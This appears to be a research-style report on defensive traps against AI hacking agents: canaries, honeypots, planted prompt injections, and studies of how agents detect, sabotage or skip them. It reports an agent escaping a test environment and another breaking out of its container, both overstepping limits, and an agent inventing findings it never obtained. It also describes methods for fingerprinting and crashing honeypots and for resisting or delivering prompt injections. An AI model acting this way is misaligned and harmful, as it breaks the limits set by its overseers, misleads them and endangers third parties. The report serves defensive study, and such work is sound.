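The operator is not always a criminal. Help Net Security reports that an ARTEX agent escaped from a security researcher's test environment and broke into an internal application at WorkOS, a developer platform. WorkOS accepted that the intrusion was unintended, and the researcher deleted the data. A counterattack could have exposed the researcher's keys and unrelated work, even though a phone call would have been enough to stop the agent.

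At the other extreme, the operator may be a state. Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One is Salt Typhoon, which had earlier compromised at least eight US telecommunications companies. A small company that takes over such a group's server may provoke retaliation it can't withstand, or interfere with an intelligence operation it knows nothing about.

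### Is there still a case for allowing it?

Supporters of counterattack can point to these agents' speed. In one case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. No police force can respond in that time, and many operators live in countries that won't extradite them. A trap acts while the agent is still connected, and it could give the defender evidence that would otherwise disappear. In the Hugging Face case, SC Media reports that investigators used logs from the hijacked machine to help reconstruct some 17,600 actions.

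These traps might also deter attacks. An agent can try thousands of targets because failure has almost no consequences for its operator. If a few of those targets let defenders seize the operator's keys and expose its other campaigns, indiscriminate attacks would become riskier. A trap is also less likely to harm an innocent visitor if defenders trigger it only after an intruder has broken into a decoy.

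But that precaution only establishes that the agent is intruding, not who owns the machine it runs on, and a trap that fires automatically within seconds leaves no time to find out. The deterrent would also be weakest against operators who isolate their agents, as the better-funded ones can. Defenders would accept legal risk, and impose some risk on strangers, mainly to catch careless attackers.

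A more defensible decoy would record whatever the agent sends it and pass the record to the model provider, the hosting company or the police. Providers can cancel API keys and hosts can disconnect hijacked machines without breaking into a computer. If someone needs to run code on the attacker's side, an agency with legal authority could do it, though it probably couldn't act within five minutes.

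## What do traps add to ordinary hardening, and do they catch legitimate agents?

Hardening means removing real weaknesses, without deceiving anyone. *Optional Traps* compared hardening with and without a trap, and hardening alone prevented every theft. The trap added a way to detect the attacker and cut off its access, but in another test it also cut off an agent that was allowed to use the service.

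### Why an undefended baseline is not enough

Suppose a company discovers that one of its web pages leaks a password. It replaces the password with a canary, and attacking agents stop getting in. Replacing the password also fixed the leak, which might have been enough to keep them out, so comparing the new site with the original can't tell us whether the canary helped.

Write $s(h,d)$ for the share of attacks that succeed, where $h$ is 1 if the defender has repaired the weakness and $d$ is 1 if there is a trap. The company has measured the left side of this equation:

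$$s(0,0)-s(1,1)=\big[s(0,0)-s(1,0)\big]+\big[s(1,0)-s(1,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the repair, and the second is the additional effect of the trap. Separating them requires testing the repaired system without a trap.

Most experiments on attacking agents lack this test. Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) used *Perry*, a system for rehearsing attacks on emulated networks, to run an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three decoy defences. The agent stole data in two of the runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them. In those 30 runs, it directed about 90% of its commands at decoys. The decoys clearly distracted the agent, but the evidence that they protected the data is weaker. Even with the three defences pooled, chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 6% of the time. The experiment also had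 no hardened network for comparison.

### Hardening with and without a canary

In *Optional Traps*, independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi runs experiments on a mock service that stores records. Its one deliberate weakness is a debug page that displays the key needed to export them. The decoys contain no hidden instructions.

In the first study, an agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model attacked the service once without decoys, once with fixed decoys and once with adaptive ones. The decoys included a backup file containing a canary key and an outdated internal interface, which produced endless new leads in the adaptive version. The agent opened none of them. In both sessions with decoys, it read the real key on the debug page and exported the records within six requests. It failed only in the session without decoys, where it found the key but kept trying the wrong export address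 until time ran out. A single run per condition can establish little, as this odd result shows.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the debug page itself. In the second study, a model with 4 billion parameters attacked the service in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the debug page returned | Real records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
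| Hardened | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with canary | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the equation, the repair accounts for all 100 percentage points and the canary for none. The canary did provide a reliable alarm. In the one session where the attacker kept its access, the agent read the canary but submitted a different, invalid key, then ran out of turns.

The service had one known weakness, and once Ghifiardi had removed it, there was no theft left for a trap to prevent. The results therefore don't show that traps never prevent theft. Testing that would require a service that still had another way in after hardening.

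The paper is also a single-author preprint that tested one mock service, with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The prompt in the second study told the agent where to look for the key and where to export the records, so the study did not test whether the agent could find the weakness. With 20 sessions per condition, the true success rate against the hardened service could still be as high as 16%, so the experimental design is more useful than the exact percentages.

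### When does detection become prevention?

An alert prevents a theft only if something stops the attacker in time. The third study in *Optional Traps* tested how quickly an alert can do this. Ghifiardi connected OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot, to a gateway in front of the service on Google Cloud. The attacker was a script with a valid key, so only the alert could stop it.

The script logged in to the honeypot, and the gateway refused the script's next export at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. The gateway then served all 100 requests from a legitimate client. It also rejected forged and replayed alerts, which an attacker might otherwise use to lock out honest users. The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, though an earlier version of the gateway took a similar 266 milliseconds.

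With automatic blocking this fast, most of the delay is the wait for the agent to take the bait. In Ghifiardi's fourth study, three attacking agents used the canary key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. Roh and colleagues' router for the Gingerbread House took a median of 27 seconds to identify ARTEX on CVE-Bench. The eight minutes' warning from Tracebit's canaries would be ample for an automatic response, but it leaves a person little time to notice the alert, work out what it means and respond.

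Singer and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the response matters. They ran scripted attackers on a network modelled on the one breached at Equifax, a US credit bureau, in 2017. Against 10 honeypots and 50 decoy credentials, two of these attackers still achieved 86% and 99% of their goals on average. When the researchers kept the same number of decoys but added software that monitored activity on each machine and detected contact with decoys more reliably, the averages fell to 3% and 0%. Each average comes from only three trials, but the differences are large. More generally, decoys without a response delayed attackers but rarely stopped them.

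### What if the defender doesn't know the weakness?

Defenders can repair only the weaknesses they know about. Mantis's design assumes the flaw is unknown, in which case the hardened condition of *Optional Traps* isn't available. Roh and colleagues argue that even when a flaw is public, agents may exploit it before the defender can install a patch.

AgentSnare provides the best evidence for this argument for deception. Wang and colleagues left the real flaw unpatched and gave the system no information about it, yet no attack succeeded. In the notation above, this compares $s(0,0)$ with $s(0,1)$, so a repair can't explain the result. Deception doesn't always have this effect, however, since most attacks still succeeded against AgentTrap.

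But the Gingerbread House experiment didn't compare traps with another alternative to hardening, a firewall that blocks visitors who send suspicious requests. Such a firewall also works without knowledge of the particular flaw. Roh and colleagues warn that the model planning their defence may have learned about the flaws during training, because all of them were public. Its success at guessing where attackers would strike may not carry over to undiscovered flaws.

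A trap could also help a hardened service in a way that Ghifiardi's second study couldn't measure. An attacker that finds one weakness closed can keep looking for another, but revoking its access ends the search. To measure this benefit, a researcher could repair one weakness, leave a second that the defender doesn't know about, and compare attacks with and without the canary. The canary would prevent a break-in whenever the agent used it before finding the second weakness.

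### Where should the bait go?

Ghifiardi concludes that bait must be placed where the attacker has to look. The agent in the first study ignored decoys beside a working route, while the agents in the second used a canary placed in the leak's old location in 19 of 20 sessions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they aren't a controlled test of placement, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that already has a working key has no reason to explore.

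How much decoys delay an attacker also depends on what it already knows. In the Equifax-like network, Singer and colleagues found that a mixture of decoys delayed an attacker that had to explore the network by 49%, but delayed one that already knew the layout by only 2.5%. The informed attacker touched the decoys only after it had stolen all the data. In a second network, modelled on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company that suffered a ransomware attack, the defenders leaked a false map and filled the area around the industrial control machines with decoys. This slowed an informed attacker by a factor of 3.2 but let it reach less important machines.

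The lesson complicates the argument about unknown weaknesses. A former leak is an excellent place for a canary, but a defender can put one there only after finding the leak, and repairing the leak already prevents its reuse. For an undiscovered flaw, the defender has to guess which route the attacker will take. AgentSnare's breadcrumbs partly avoid this problem because they are in places that attackers routinely inspect, whatever the flaw. However, legitimate agents may read the same places.

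### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

Canaries can catch legitimate agents, although they are useful because honest users are supposed to have no reason to touch them. Ghifiardi's fourth study put groups of attacking agents and one legitimate agent on the same service. In one session, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but still opened the debug page, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost its access.

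This agent ran on the 4-billion-parameter model, and a more capable model might have kept to its assigned key. In another session, a legitimate agent on the 9.7-billion-parameter model saw the canary and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate how often legitimate agents use canaries, but they show that using one is not proof of hostile intent.

Legitimate agents can also resemble intruders during ordinary work. Sophos examined a week of data from Windows computers in June 2026 and found that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules written to catch human attackers (reported in The Hacker News, 2026). The assistants decrypted passwords saved in browsers, listed stored credentials and downloaded files with built-in system tools. The rules detected suspicious behaviour rather than contact with decoys, but an assistant that searches through credentials could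 easily come across a canary.

Some canaries target such assistants deliberately. Thinkst (2026), the company behind OpenCanary, offers one disguised as a settings file that lists the outside tools a coding assistant can use. The company recommends putting it where Claude Code, Cursor and similar programs normally keep these files, to raise an alert about an "overly-curious agent". An intruder's assistant and a developer's own are both likely to look there, so the defender can't tell from the alert alone which one triggered it. The defender can set the canary to alert only when an agent calls the fake tool, not when it merely connects, which should reduce accidental alarms.

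Even a low rate of accidents can produce more false alarms than real ones, because legitimate sessions far outnumber intrusions. Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent sessions for every intrusion, its canary catches 95% of intruders, and one legitimate session in 1,000 uses the canary by mistake. The service will get about ten false alarms for every real one. These numbers are invented, but the value of an alert depends heavily on how often legitimate sessions use the canary by mistake, and researchers have barely measured that rate.

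In the best available test, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler through their defended applications 117 times, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. It marked the crawler as a suspect twice, both times on an application whose broken links produced a burst of missing-page errors. That is encouraging, but even if all the runs were independent, the result would be compatible with the router wrongly confirming about 3% of such visits. The crawler also only followed links, whereas a legitimate AI agent might log in, search, upload files or choose between credentials.

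### Text that stops every agent

Planted instructions and context bombs can harm a legitimate agent more directly, because reading them may be enough to stop its work. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested four texts meant to halt web-browsing agents. The researchers put each text on the second page an agent opened, and gave agents running on GPT-5.2 harmful tasks and 250 harmless ones.

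| Planted text | Harmful runs halted on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Direct order to stop | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Text optimised to make the agent judge its task illegitimate | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| String of characters optimised to cause a refusal | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The order to stop and the legal warning made harmless tasks almost impossible to complete. The third text was more selective, but it still cut the agents' normal success rate on them by nearly three-quarters. The two percentage columns aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 refused many of the harmful tasks before it reached the text, and the second column doesn't count those refusals. The experiment tested only one model on harmless tasks, and most of its harmful tasks involved things like harassment and misinformation rather than break-ins.

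Tracebit's context bombs probably carry a similar risk, because the texts that passed its screening had already stopped agents that were doing routine maintenance. Tracebit suggests that a company using only American models could plant texts that stop Chinese ones, although this would leave it less protected against an attacker using an American model. Tracebit also suggests putting the text where a targeted search is unlikely to find it, since an intruder tends to read every stored password, while an agent fixing a fault needs only one.

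The second precaution would not protect a security scanner, whose job may be to check every stored password. Many of the attacking agents in these experiments, including PentestGPT and CAI, are tools for authorised security testing. If a company hires testers who use them, its own traps may ruin the test. It could exempt the testers' agents from the traps, but then the test would leave out a defence that a real intruder would face.

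### Limiting the damage from false alarms

Careful placement can reduce the harm to legitimate agents even when a trap cannot distinguish them from attackers. Lee and colleagues recommend planting their texts only where misuse would be serious, such as on payment pages, in account settings and at URLs that export data in bulk. AgentTrap's sentinel endpoints work similarly, since ordinary visitors have no reason to open them.

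A company can also redesign its own agents so that they never have to choose between a real key and a canary. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the software that runs the agent's tools holds the real keys and the model sees only canaries. The model can still request legitimate actions, and a canary in its output reveals an attempted leak. The design is meant to detect someone stealing credentials through the company's own agent, but it could also prevent the mistake in Ghifiardi's study. It doesn't help with customers' agents, whose software the company doesn't control.

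The response to an alert should also be easy to undo. Ghifiardi's gateway blocks only the client that used the canary, and only for 15 minutes. The Gingerbread House has no automatic way to return clients to the real site, so a legitimate customer it misidentified would keep using the fake copy, perhaps entering orders that never reach the real shop. Roh and colleagues advise operators of such a system to keep a way to release people from it. A short block gives the defender time to check whether an alert was genuine, and does little more than delay an honest agent.

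## Can an attacking agent learn to recognise and resist the traps?

An attacking agent can recognise familiar honeypots if its operator tells it what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents given this information identified 97% of the honeypots they met, while the same agents without it identified 19%. The newest commercial models also reject most planted instructions without the operator's help. These skills are much less useful against a new kind of honeypot or a trap that contains no instruction. A suspicious agent may also pass over real machines that it could have broken into.

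### Teaching an agent the signs

Honeypots imitate other software imperfectly. Cowrie, for example, imitates a server that accepts remote logins over SSH, the standard protocol for them, but it can let visitors in with any username and password. Researchers call such a giveaway a fingerprint. They have published many fingerprints, and the people who run attacking agents can read about them too.

Cordeiro and colleagues built an agent called Rouxii to test how much this knowledge helps. A language model chooses which probes to run, and ordinary programs carry them out. The model then labels each service as real, absent or a honeypot. In one version, the model sees only the raw results. In the other, which is otherwise identical, a program adds a note to each result pointing out any known fingerprints, and the prompt explains how to reach a verdict from them.

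The experiment used three honeypots: Cowrie; Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller with a web page and two industrial protocols (Modbus and S7); and GasPot, which imitates a petrol station's fuel tank gauge. The target machine ran Cowrie, a real SSH server or neither, with or without each of the other two honeypots. The researchers tested 11 of the 12 possible combinations, leaving out the empty one. They ran each combination 12 times with each of three models small enough to run locally: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. These runs, together with tests of PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT, produced 1,544 attack reports.

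| Honeypot service | Identified without hints | Identified with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, SSH | 98 of 144 | 141 of 144 |
| Conpot, Modbus | 0 of 216 | 194 of 216 |
| Conpot, S7 | 4 of 216 | 215 of 216 |
| Conpot, web page | 82 of 216 | 215 of 216 |
| GasPot, tank gauge | 5 of 216 | 214 of 216 |
| All | 189 of 1,008 | 979 of 1,008 |

The gap is too consistent to be chance. In each of the twelve cycles, the models identified at most 23.8% of the honeypots without hints and at least 94.0% with them. The low overall figure without hints comes mostly from the industrial services. The models caught about two-thirds of the Cowrie (SSH) honeypots unaided, probably because SSH is much more common than Modbus in their training text.

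In both versions, the probes recorded at least one relevant signal for nearly every service the models labelled, but without the hints the models rarely connected it with deception. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection. "Knowledge" might be a better word than "framing", since the hints told the model what particular replies meant.

### How far does the 97% figure reach?

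The hints gave the model fingerprints of the same three honeypots that the researchers had deployed, along with a rule for using them. A short conventional program could have applied that rule, so the result shows that models follow such hints reliably, but not that they are good at spotting deception in general.

A defender can remove a known fingerprint by changing the detail that gives the honeypot away, but many defenders don't. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had gone at least 31 months without an update.

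Rouxii rarely mistook the real SSH server for a honeypot. It did so in 1 of 142 verdicts (0.7%) with the hints and 7 of 142 without them. But all the verdicts concerned the same server software in the same laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would misjudge a company's old or oddly configured server.

The experiment also included no real industrial devices. An agent that called every industrial service it found a honeypot would have been right every time, so the high scores for Conpot and GasPot don't establish that the agent could tell them from real devices.

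Honeypots that use a language model to write their replies may be harder to recognise. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing web honeypots of this kind, reports that they largely fooled hacking agents and kept them interacting about 2.6 times as long as rule-based honeypots did. AgentSnare's invented server also remained effective against Rouxii. However, *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, reports that some older detection methods still work on the new honeypots. For example, trying to download and use a file often exposes a fake.

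### What agents did without the hints

PentestGPT did much worse than Rouxii. Of the 1,008 honeypot services it faced, it reached a verdict on only 382. It stalled on 511 and made up findings about the other 115, which it had failed to communicate with. Runs with DeepSeek-R1 took nearly two and a half hours on average, while Rouxii without hints needed about five minutes.

The stalls came mainly from the industrial honeypots, which answer only messages in their own protocols. PentestGPT tried to reach them with general-purpose tools such as netcat, which can open a connection but do not implement Modbus or S7. The honeypot accepted the connection and waited for a valid message, while the agent received nothing useful and tried again. In the 115 cases, the model eventually invented a result. This may be worse for the operator than a stall because it looks like progress.

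Cordeiro and colleagues treat the stalls as a success for the honeypots. That is doubtful, because a real industrial controller would also ignore a message in the wrong protocol. PentestGPT might have stalled just as often on genuine equipment.

The agents without hints did find some clues themselves. One noticed that a server accepted nonsensical usernames, and another that a common command lacked one of its usual options. A third became suspicious of a web page because it had last changed in 1993 and because the server gave the current date as 16 July 2026, which the agent thought was in the future. The agent was probably wrong to be suspicious of the date, since the study dates from 2026 and it seems not to have known the year.

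This kind of suspicion was a poor guide to which servers were fake. The table compares how often each agent called the Cowrie honeypot and the real SSH server a honeypot, counting cases without a verdict as "no":

| Agent | Cowrie called a honeypot | Real server called a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii with hints | 141 of 144 | 1 of 144 |
| Rouxii without hints | 98 of 144 | 7 of 144 |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 31 of 198 | 35 of 198 |
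| PentestGPT | 8 of 144 | 19 of 144 |

PentestGPT was suspicious of the real server more often than of the honeypot, and HackingBuddyGPT was about equally suspicious of both. If an operator had told either agent to skip anything it found suspicious, the agent would have missed real targets and still fallen for most of the traps.

### Attacking the honeypot

An intruder who recognises a honeypot normally leaves. Cordeiro and colleagues also let Rouxii sabotage it, using flaws they had found by studying the honeypots' source code.

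A single malformed message sent Conpot into an endless loop. Its ports still looked open to a simple monitoring check, but none of its services responded, and its log contained no trace of the failure. The defender had to restart it. GasPot accepts some commands without a login, which let the agent change the station name the honeypot shows to later visitors. This would make the defender's records of those visits unreliable. Cowrie mishandled a request, which made the session hang until it timed out. Its maintainers have since fixed this flaw. GasPot's weakness is harder to call a bug, because the old fuel gauges it imitates have equally weak defences.

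When Rouxii recognised a honeypot and could choose whether to attack, the version with hints attacked in 655 of 663 cases and the version without hints in 140 of 195. Across all the honeypots that reached this stage, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time with hints and 34% without. The prompt described the work as an authorised test and the researchers supplied the attacks, so these figures measure the models' willingness more than their skill.

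An agent has to probe a honeypot to recognise it, so a defender who immediately sends each alert to a separate machine will have the first warning before the agent can sabotage the honeypot. The defender still loses the record of everything that follows. A monitoring program that regularly sends the honeypot a valid request and checks the response would at least detect a failure like Conpot's.

### Skipping suspected honeypots

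An operator usually cares less about identifying honeypots than about getting into real machines before the money runs out. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent on a fixed budget should use its imperfect suspicions about which machines are honeypots. The agent was based on CAI and ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. It could choose from 20 machines, of which 12 were real machines with known weaknesses and eight were honeypots.

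The agent gives each machine $i$ a score:

$$s_i = b_iV_i - (1-b_i)P - \mu c_i$$

Here $b_i$ measures how genuine the machine seems, from 0 to 1, and $V_i$ is the severity of its known weakness. $P$ is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and $c_i$ is what the agent has already spent on this machine. The weight $\mu$ rises when the agent is spending its budget too quickly. The agent attacks the machine with the highest positive score.

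To estimate $b_i$, a program sends unusual messages to the service and compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real servers. The agent rejects a machine outright only if two probes both point to a honeypot. This check rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. A simpler check of the banner alone rejected three honeypots and one real machine.

The cautious check looks better, but the two differ by only one machine in each column. Even if the cautious check wrongly rejected 22% of real machines in general, it would have about a 5% chance of rejecting none of these twelve.

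After breaking in, the agent also tests whether commands behave as they would on a working computer, then tries to make the machine contact a server that the attacker controls. This separated all eight honeypots from the eight real machines in the test. That result was close to guaranteed, because Xie and colleagues had blocked outgoing connections from the honeypots and allowed them from the real machines.

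The test exploits a real giveaway, because a responsible defender stops a honeypot from attacking anyone else. *SoK* notes that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, have looked for this restriction. But well-run companies also restrict outgoing connections from their real servers. On such a network, the agent would break into a genuine server, conclude that it was fake and leave. This kind of false alarm wastes the most resources for an operator, because the agent has already completed the break-in.

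Xie and colleagues compared their method with choosing machines at random and with dividing the money equally. With $5 per run, their agent broke into 11 real machines over three runs, compared with 9 for equal division and 7 for random choice. The maximum was 12, because the agent could break into only four of the real machines. With $1 per run, the agent made one break-in over three runs with each method.

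They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the first check, the agent broke into 10 machines but wasted $0.61 per run on honeypots instead of $0.18. Without the check after entry, it broke into 8. Without the $\mu c_i$ term, it broke into one, apparently because it no longer gave up on a machine that was using up its budget. Readiness to give up mattered far more than the ability to recognise a honeypot. It should also help against a tarpit, because an agent with a spending rule can leave without realising that the tarpit is fake.

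### Resisting planted instructions

Recognising honeypots doesn't by itself protect an agent from prompt injection, because the agent has to read the target's reply before it can judge whether the target is real. Developers mainly rely on training and filters to make agents resist injection.

Developers train the model on tasks where a web page or a tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and they reward the model for carrying on with the request. The model gradually learns to rank instructions by their source. Outside the model, one filter may scan tool output for planted instructions, and another may review risky actions before the harness carries them out.

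The system cards that developers publish with new models now measure both. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

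Progress has been fast. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The two benchmarks may not contain the same attacks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Filters reduce the rates further. The next table combines figures that Anthropic published for its browser extension with system card results reported by VentureBeat and The Space Lab. The rows come from different tests, so figures are comparable only within each row.

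| Model and setting | Attacks succeeding without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, web browser | 3.70% | 0% |

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that, before filters, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03% in coding and about 31% in a browser. Attacking agents work mostly through a command line, which is closer to the coding tests, where models tend to be more resistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) is less reassuring for operators of these agents. It reports that OpenAI's models rarely failed when injections came through the chat window but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which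 is the only route open to a defender.

The models released in the autumn continued this improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) says that the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapted to it, but did worse than the larger 5.5 models on the Gray Swan benchmark.

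### Can an operator use this resistance?

The operator of an attacking agent can't always use the most resistant models. Haiku 5.5's safeguards block penetration testing, according to Help Net Security. Even with the safeguards off, a pre-release version completed only 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. An operator who chooses an open-weight model to avoid such restrictions also loses the provider's filters and has to build replacements. The model itself may also be less resistant. AgentTrap obtained keys only from agents running on DeepSeek models, while the Claude models refused its request.

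The published tests also differ from a defender's situation. They use instructions that go against the user's wishes, whereas Mantis's payloads appear to advance the operator's attack, so the conflict is less obvious. But many of the tests give the prompt injector more chances to adapt and retry than a defender would have.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C warns that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Like Heckel, he points out that a model, unlike a database, has no built-in boundary between commands and data, and that training and filters can only approximate one. He is particularly sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

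The 2026 results don't contradict him, because he was writing about eliminating the weakness and most of the measured rates are low but not zero. The zero for Opus 5 comes from only 129 browser scenarios, and a true attack success rate of around 2% could also produce it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result as a possible breakthrough.

A payload that works once in 500 visits gains a defender little, but it is still a risk for an operator whose agent attacks many machines. If the agent met 1,000 trapped servers and each independently had a 0.2% chance of hijacking it, the chance of at least one hijack would be $1-0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that resists a trick once tends to resist it again.

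David C advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can then do. One rule he recommends is that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, this rule would cripple an attacking agent, because almost everything the agent reads comes from its target, and no operator would knowingly let the target choose which commands to run. A sandbox is a compromise that lets the agent act on the target's replies but limits the damage a successful injection can do.

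Some defenders have responded to better models by giving up planted instructions. Pasquini and Ateniese, who helped create Mantis, also co-wrote *Say Shibboleth*, which describes fake services that make an agent do something informative before rewarding it. One releases credentials only after the agent submits a written record of a proposed change. The agent's text, combined with any model name it declared, identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When agents were told to give a false name, their writing still helped identify the model. Better resistance to injection doesn't help an agent here, because it is only filling in a form to get the reward.

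### When suspicion protects real machines

An operator who fears traps may leave real systems alone, which is as good for the defender as a successful trap. Cordeiro and colleagues asked Rouxii for its next move, then asked again after telling it that some services were honeypots. After the warning, the version of Rouxii with hints chose to avoid 40% of the services it had planned to attack, compared with 23% for the version without hints. These figures combine real services and honeypots, so we can't tell from them how many real services the warning would have saved.

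Xie and colleagues' formula helps to show when suspicion should deter an attack. If the agent has not yet spent anything on a machine, the score is positive only when

$$1-b_i < \frac{V_i}{V_i+P}$$

Suppose we treat $1-b_i$ as the probability that the machine is a honeypot, although Xie and colleagues caution that the score isn't calibrated for this. They set the penalty $P$ to 0.438, based on the money an agent typically wasted in a honeypot. For a severe weakness with $V_i=0.98$, the formula then favours attacking until the probability of a honeypot reaches 69%. With a penalty ten times as high, the agent should give up at 18%.

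Wasted model fees are therefore a weak deterrent. A honeypot that exposes the operator's other campaigns or gets its accounts closed does much more harm, so the operator has reason to skip many more machines, including real ones. An operator with little to lose, such as someone running a cheap agent through a stolen account, may attack everything regardless.

A defender could try to cause false alarms by making real servers look like honeypots, for example by copying one of Cowrie's harmless fingerprints. Rouxii followed its hints so closely that it might well skip such a server. Neither Cordeiro and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested this, but Tracebit tried a similar approach, with mixed results, using a fake security report that passed off real targets as canaries.

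Disguising a real server as a honeypot is risky because agents don't always avoid honeypots they recognise. Even after the reminder about honeypots, Rouxii with hints recommended attacking 21% of the services it had identified as fake. The disguise would also become less useful as operators acquired better fingerprints. PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT doubted a real server because they had been made generally suspicious, but Rouxii used specific knowledge to find nearly all the honeypots and raised only one false alarm.

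## Have these traps caught AI intruders outside the laboratory?

Traps have exposed AI intruders on the public internet, but only a few cases are well documented. In 2026, attacking agents repeated a hidden marker that the security company Sysdig had planted on a vulnerable server, and the operators of another agent sent its full instructions to a fake AI service that Symantec ran. Nobody appears to have published a case in which planted text diverted or stopped a real attack.

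### Palisade's public honeypot

To count AI intruders, Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, the imitation SSH server, and ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, they gave it domain names that suggested government and defence systems and listed it on Shodan and Censys, search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines. They hid prompts in the login banner, the output of common commands and some of the files.

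The honeypot sorts its visitors in three steps:

1. It records every interaction. Most come from ordinary bots, which run the same script on every server they find.
2. A planted prompt calls for something that requires understanding the text, such as running an invented command with the name of the first US president. A script can't do this. A visitor that complies counts as a "potential" AI agent, and a second prompt then asks for its original instructions.
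3. The honeypot measures how quickly the visitor responds. A person could also obey the prompt, but more slowly. A visitor that passes the first test and usually responds within about 1.7 seconds counts as "confirmed".

Timing alone would not distinguish AI agents from ordinary bots, because most bots are just as fast. Obeying the prompt would not be enough to identify an AI agent either, since one visitor obeyed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that this was a person playing along.

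In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers*, written around the same time, reports one confirmed agent. By December 2025, Reworr and Volkov's public dashboard listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

### Why three confirmed agents is not a measure of prevalence

Suppose AI agents carried out $N$ attacks across the internet while the honeypot was running. The number it would confirm is roughly

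$$C = N \times r \times o \times f$$

where $r$ is the share that reach the honeypot and read a prompt, $o$ is the share of those that obey it, and $f$ is the share of those that respond fast enough. The dashboard gives only $C = 3$. If $r$ were 10% and the other two were 50%, there would have been about 120 attacks. If $r$ were 1% and the others 10%, there would have been about 30,000.

The count of three is therefore a minimum, and it covers only agents that attack weakly protected SSH servers without human help, obey planted prompts and respond quickly. It is a minimum only if the tests produced no false positives. Reworr planned to measure the tests' accuracy but gives no figures.

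One attacker can produce many interactions, so dividing three by 16.6 million does not give the share of attackers that use AI. The busiest address on the dashboard produced 156,368 interactions. The figure of 14 potential agents also counts attempts rather than separate attackers. Those attempts came from seven addresses, three of which made ten of them.

Newer agents may be harder to catch this way. *Say Shibboleth*, which Reworr co-wrote, tested a published injection of the type that had worked best in Palisade's trials. The injection asked agents running on five recent models to report which model they used. No agent correctly named its model in 30 runs, and every agent whose reasoning the researchers analysed recognised the injection while still attacking. But the agents sent 27 replies, mostly empty or false, so a trap triggered by any reaction might still have detected them. Timing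 checks could also miss a model that reasons at length before each command.

The dashboard's data also end before the release of ARTEX in July 2026, so they reveal nothing about the wave of attacks that followed.

### Sysdig's hidden marker

The clearest cases are attacks on marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. A flaw in marimo let anyone who connected open a command line without a password. Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (May 2026) described an intruder that moved from a marimo server to an internal database. The company called this the first intrusion by an AI agent that it had captured. Sysdig later observed another agent break out of its container and read the host machine's password file.

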